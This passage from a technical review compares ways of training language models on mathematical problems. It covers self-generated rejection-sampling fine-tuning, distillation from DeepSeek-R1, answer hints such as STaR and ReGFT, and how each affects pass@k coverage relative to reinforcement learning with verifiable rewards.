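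Lin and colleagues also applied GRPO to their finished prover. Pass@32 rose from 57.5% to 60.5%, but pass@3200 rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%, as expected from sharpening. RFT can show a similar pattern when the prover is already strong. *FormalML* (2025) describes a single round of RFT on two recent provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, with especially large gains at pass@1.

Some of the lasting gains may come from greater skill with Lean. Lin and colleagues translated one problem about even functions into Lean in two ways, and their prover succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts on one version and in none on the other. Its proofs often rely on a command called nlinarith, which can prove many inequalities automatically. A prover that learns when to use such commands can prove new theorems without learning much new mathematics.

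## Training on correct solutions from a stronger model

Self-generated RFT stalls when the model almost never solves the remaining problems. A teacher removes this obstacle by providing solutions the student would never have written itself.

Let τ(y|x) be the probability that the teacher writes solution y to problem x, and let p_τ(x) be the teacher's chance of a correct sample. After filtering, the training solutions follow

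$$q_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\tau(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{p_\tau(x)}$$

This is the formula for self-generated RFT with the teacher's probabilities in place of the student's. Because the student's probabilities don't appear in it, the support argument doesn't limit the training data. A problem that the student solves once in a billion attempts enters the training set if the teacher solves it. Problems that the teacher never solves are still left out.

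The probability a student gives to a solution does affect how far training has to move it. Wu and colleagues measured such probabilities using perplexity, which is 2 if a model gives the tokens of a text a probability of one half on (geometric) average, and higher if the text is less likely. They took AIME 2024 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had failed in every attempt and measured its perplexity on other models' reasoning about them. The perplexity was 1.82 for reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, whose solutions this model had already trained on, and 8.76 for reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4. At these values, the model would write a particular 100-token passage with a probability of about 10⁻²⁶ for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 10⁻⁹⁴ for Claude's. Fine-tuning can train on either passage without the model having to sample it first.

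### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known use of this method. DeepSeek first trained a very large model with reinforcement learning, then sampled several solutions per problem from it and kept only the correct ones. For some problems, DeepSeek used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to check the output against a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained, including 395,000 in mathematics averaging about 6,100 tokens each. DeepSeek added roughly 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks.

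DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models on the 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterward. The table shows their scores and those of a Qwen2.5-32B model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps.

| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, vote over 64 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% | 83.9% | 16.9% |
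| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 83.3% | 92.8% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4% | 80.0% | 89.1% | 39.6% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 80.0% | 93.9% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0% | 86.7% | 94.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 60.0% | 91.6% | 40.2% |

On AIME 2024, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored higher with one attempt per problem than the reinforcement-learning model did by voting over 64 attempts. R1, the teacher, scored 79.8% with one attempt. The comparison favors distillation partly because it leaves out the compute used to train R1.

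DeepSeek used the same data to train R1 itself, which was close to RFT on self-generated solutions. The effect on coding was small, and the model family that wrote the solutions gained much less from them than other models did. Between the intermediate models before and after this step, LiveCodeBench accuracy went from 81.8% to 81.4% on medium problems and from 30.4% to 33.2% on hard ones.

Distillation doesn't always beat reinforcement learning, however. He, Liang and colleagues (2025) built *DeepMath-103K*, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, each with three solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these solutions and, separately, with the reinforcement learning method GRPO on the same problems. On MATH-500, the model's score rose from 54.8% to 69.2% with one R1 solution per problem, to 74.1% with all three, and to 85.5% with GRPO. On AIME 2024, the distilled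 version scored 13.8%, against 20.4% for GRPO and 55.5% for DeepSeek's own distilled 7-billion-parameter model.

DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has extra mathematical pretraining, and used more than twice as many examples. Those differences may explain part of the 42-point gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that He and colleagues' training settings were poorly suited to distillation.

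Other developers soon copied the recipe. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these efforts, describes several groups that fine-tuned small models on checked R1 solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Developers also added reinforcement learning after distillation, a step DeepSeek had expected to help. He and colleagues used it to raise the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model from 29.4% to 37.3%.

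Some open models from 2026, including ZGCM-1 and Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, keep both stages. For Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, Tencent uses a further-trained version of the student as the teacher, so it doesn't need a stronger outside model.

### Coverage after distillation

Higher accuracy could still come from sharpening. Yue and colleagues therefore compared pass@k curves for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the distilled model that DeepSeek built from it. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every k they tested, whereas a version trained with RLVR fell below the base model at large k. The distillation comparison covers only one pair of models, and the distilled model was trained on 800,000 examples from a far larger model.

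In a closer comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath-103K in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, an RLVR algorithm. R1 generated the dataset's worked solutions, so the supervised version presumably learned from a teacher. The table shows pass@256, and its last column shows how many problems the supervised version solved but the base model did not, and vice versa.

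| Benchmark | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | RLVR | Gained and lost by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 4 and 4 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 5 and 1 |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% | 0 and 0 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% | 15 and 2 |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.1% | 28 and 18 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% | 49 and 25 |

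Fine-tuning maintained or raised coverage on all six benchmarks, while RLVR lowered it on four. Across them, the fine-tuned model gained 101 problems and lost 50. By chance alone, about 76 of those 151 changes would be gains, give or take 12, so chance doesn't explain the result. On OlympiadBench, fine-tuning gained about twice as many problems as it lost, while RLVR gained 25 and lost 61.

At one attempt, however, the RLVR model scored higher on MATH-500 (85.0% to 78.2%) and Minerva (40.8% to 36.0%), and the two models tied on both AIME exams. The fine-tuned model overtook the RLVR model at 16 attempts on MATH-500 and Minerva. A developer who compared only pass@1 would have chosen RLVR and missed the loss of coverage.

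The two versions also received different information, since RLVR had only the final answers and the fine-tuned model had R1's reasoning. For that reason, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) call this kind of comparison apples to oranges in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. Testing whether training only on successes protects coverage would also require a version trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own correct solutions to the same problems.

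### A teacher that knows no more than the student

Kim and colleagues did test self-generated RFT in another experiment, but they measured only its accuracy. They sampled 256 solutions to each MATH training problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a pretrained-only model, and trained it on up to eight correct solutions per problem. They then repeated the training with solutions from a version of the model already trained with RLVR on the same problems.

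| Model | Training problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Base model trained on its own solutions | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Base model trained on the RLVR model's solutions | 80.5% | 74.2% |
| RLVR model | 80.9% | 74.8% |

Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct solutions helped on the training problems but hardly at all on new ones. Fine-tuning it on the RLVR model's correct solutions gave almost the full benefit of RLVR. Yet within 256 attempts, the RLVR model solved no more of the training problems than the base model did (97.1% versus 97.2%). Much of a student's gain in single-attempt accuracy can therefore come from a teacher that is more reliable but doesn't solve more problems.

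Kim and colleagues infer that RLVR produced good solutions absent from the base model's output. This doesn't follow, because the base model may have written a few equally good solutions that an answer check can't pick out. The same objection applies to Wen and colleagues' similar experiment.

### New knowledge and reasoning style

A solution from an outside teacher can contain facts and methods that the student lacks, and it also demonstrates a way of working. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving the student teacher solutions only for problems it could already solve:

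1. They sampled 256 solutions per MATH training problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and removed every problem it never solved.
2. They had QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, write eight solutions to each remaining problem.
3. They trained the student on up to four correct ones per problem.

Kim and colleagues reasoned that a student model trained on QwQ's correct solutions would learn QwQ's style without new knowledge. The student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew, and in places the base model overtook it. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of the base model throughout. On AIME 2025, it solved 70.0% of problems within 256 attempts, against 56.7% for the base model, which was still at 56.7% after 512. Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation widens coverage only when it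 brings in new knowledge.

Their experiment doesn't isolate knowledge well. The base model solved 97.2% of the 7,500 training problems at least once, so removing the others took out only about 210, too few to explain the difference between the two distilled models. DeepSeek's model also had a different teacher, different problems and more training examples (800,000, compared with at most about 29,000 for Kim and colleagues' model). Even when the student can solve a problem, the teacher's solution may use a method the student doesn't know.

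The result shows that a stronger teacher is not enough to widen coverage. On MATH problems, most of which the student could already solve, distillation acted much like sharpening. Coverage rose in Wu and colleagues' experiment, which used more problems and harder ones. This fits the idea that coverage widens only when the student sees solutions to problems it cannot already solve, but the two experiments also differ in teacher, student and amount of data.

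Kim and colleagues also found that their distilled model became worse at some hard problems. Of 18 test problems that the base model had solved in one to four of 256 attempts, the distilled model never solved seven, DeepSeek's model never solved two, and a model trained with RLVR never solved three. Some of these failures could be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail every attempt in 37% of sets of 256. If the 18 problems were spread evenly between one and four successes, an unchanged model would miss about two or three. Only the distilled model missed many more than that, and the sample of problems is very small.

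### Flexible reasoning from 920 examples

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, give the strongest evidence that style matters. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had DeepSeek-R1 write one solution to each, and trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on those solutions for five passes. They compared the result with three models that other developers had trained from the same base with RLVR, on 8,000 to 57,000 problems. For each measure, the table shows the highest of the three RLVR scores.

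| Test | Measure | Base model | Best of three RLVR models | Trained on 920 R1 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | pass@1 | 16.8% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| AIME 2024 | pass@8 | 46.9% | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@1 | 8.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@8 | 27.9% | 53.4% | 74.7% |
| HMMT February 2025 | pass@1 | 1.9% | 20.9% | 34.6% |
| HMMT February 2025 | pass@8 | 10.0% | 38.3% | 65.0% |

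HMMT is another American high-school competition. The 920 solutions can't contain much of the mathematics that these tests cover, so most of the improvement probably comes from using existing knowledge better. This would fit Kim and colleagues' view if the base model caught up at large k, but eight attempts are too few to tell.

The distilled model writes like its teacher. It often uses words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which almost never appear in solutions from the base model or from DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the RLVR models. Hu and colleagues link these words to two behaviors, which they together call flexible reasoning. The model tries several approaches to a problem, and it checks its progress and goes back when something looks wrong. On AIME 2025, GPT-4o counted about eight instances of each behavior per solution, far more than for the RLVR models.

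To test whether the words themselves mattered, Hu and colleagues blocked the model from producing them. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 and from 93.8% to 91.7% on MATH-500. The model still did about as well as the RLVR models, partly because it expressed the same changes of direction in other ways. In one solution, it wrote in Chinese that its method might take too long and that there might be a better one.

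In the blocking experiment, interfering with this way of writing did harm, but blocking common words such as "but" and "me" might harm any model. The habits' link to accuracy is also hard to separate from solution length. The distilled model's AIME 2024 solutions averaged about 14,000 tokens, compared with 7,900 for DAPO-Qwen-32B and 1,100 for the base model. Longer solutions have room for more changes of direction, but also for more calculation and checking.

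This change would be hard to produce with one round of self-generated RFT. If a base model almost never backtracks, almost none of its correct solutions contain backtracking, and filtering by the final answer does little to increase their share. With a teacher's solutions, every training example includes backtracking.

### Teacher solutions with wrong answers

Hu and colleagues didn't remove solutions with wrong answers. R1 was right on 85.4% of the 920 problems, so the student trained on about 134 wrong solutions and still beat all three RLVR models. Training on a strong teacher's solutions can therefore produce large gains without a correctness filter. The experiment doesn't measure how much the wrong solutions hurt the student, because Hu and colleagues compared it with models trained by other methods, not with one trained on only the correct solutions.

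When a model trains on its own solutions instead of a stronger model's, the answer key is the only outside information about which solutions are good. Without filtering against it, the training target is the model's existing distribution π, so training on unlimited samples would not change the model. With limited samples, the model drifts and can get worse, as it did in Zhang's unfiltered rounds.

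With a teacher, even unfiltered training moves the student toward τ, which is already a better distribution than π. Filtering then makes a smaller correction. Removing the failures of a source that is right 85.4% of the time changes its distribution by a KL divergence of −log 0.854, or 0.16. For a source that is right 16.8% of the time, like Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, the change is 1.78.

Wrong solutions from a strong teacher may be useful. They tend to come from hard problems, and much of their reasoning can be sound. If the teacher gets only one attempt at a problem, filtering out a wrong solution also removes the problem. By contrast, DeepMath-103K (He et al.) used a strict filter, which kept a problem only if all three R1 solutions gave the same answer and that answer matched the original source's answer where one was available. A problem that R1 solves half the time would yield three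 correct solutions only one time in eight, so this filter favors problems that R1 solves reliably. It can also let through a wrong answer that R1 gives consistently.

### Hints that help a model write its own solutions

Between self-generated RFT and distillation are methods that give the student outside information while it writes its own solutions. The developer puts a hint h in the prompt, filters the solutions, and then removes the hint before training. The training solutions follow

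$$q_h(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x, h)\, r(x,y)}{p(x,h)}$$

where p(x, h) is the model's chance of a correct sample with the hint. The model writes every solution, but its success rate without the hint no longer determines how many correct ones the developer can collect.

STaR's version, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization, gives the model the correct answer as a hint. The answer check then tests almost nothing, because the model can write faulty reasoning and end with the answer from the prompt. Suppose that without the hint, a model reaches the right answer by sound reasoning in 1% of attempts and by faulty reasoning in another 1%, so half the kept solutions are sound. If the hint raises these figures to 2% and 78%, only one kept solution in 40 is sound. Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues found that rationalization greatly increased false positives, so they left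 it out of ReST-EM.

In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce ReGFT, a method that gives the model the first 80% of the sentences in a human-written solution as a hint. The withheld sentences usually contain the answer. They instruct the model to work out its own solution, and it may use the ideas in the hint.

Wu and colleagues tested the method with an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B on the 4,428 olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 68.6% without hints and 70.8% with them. It solved 259 problems only with hints and 160 only without. Another 64 attempts without hints would also have solved some of the 259, which Wu and colleagues present as problems that hints made solvable. The net gain of 99 problems, about 2% of the set, is therefore a better guide to the effect of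 the hints.

The model failed on 29% of the problems even with most of a correct solution in the prompt. Wu and colleagues say this is because the model can't always follow advanced human arguments and because the verifier rejects some correct solutions to open-ended problems and proofs.

They then fine-tuned the model on hard problems, which it had solved in fewer than 4 of 16 attempts. One version trained only on the model's own unaided correct solutions (self-generated RFT), and the other also trained on solutions written with hints. Finally, they applied DAPO to both versions and to the original model. The table's benchmark columns show accuracy before and after DAPO. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 problems harder than AIME's.

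| Starting model | Training problems, pass@64 before DAPO | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.6% | 59.2% → 67.1% | 46.7% → 60.5% | 30.5% → 39.8% |
| Self-generated RFT | 70.2% | 62.1% → 68.3% | 46.8% → 60.8% | 31.3% → 38.3% |
| ReGFT | 72.5% | 60.0% → 70.0% | 47.8% → 61.6% | 31.3% → 40.3% |

Self-generated RFT raised coverage of the training problems by 1.6 points, and ReGFT raised it by 3.9. Both models had trained on solutions to many of these problems, so the gains may partly come from memorization. On the benchmarks, the two were about equal before DAPO, and ReGFT was 0.8 to 2.0 points ahead afterward. Training directly on the human solutions worked much worse, as it had for PaLM 2 and for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K.

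Wu and colleagues also drew 1,024 samples per benchmark problem to compare coverage after DAPO. The model that started from ReGFT had the highest pass@k on AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME, and its lead persisted as k grew. The model that started from self-generated RFT beat the one with no fine-tuning at small k, but that lead shrank as k grew. These results are consistent with the idea that training on unaided solutions mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, while training on hinted solutions extends the range of problems it can solve.

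However, the models in these curves had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the curves are evidence about RLVR from different starting points. Even without prior fine-tuning, DAPO raised pass@k over a wide range of k, unlike in most of Yue and colleagues' comparisons. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to a different base model and to sampling more solutions per problem during training. Much of the improvement in coverage may therefore come from the reinforcement learning, with the hints contributing less.
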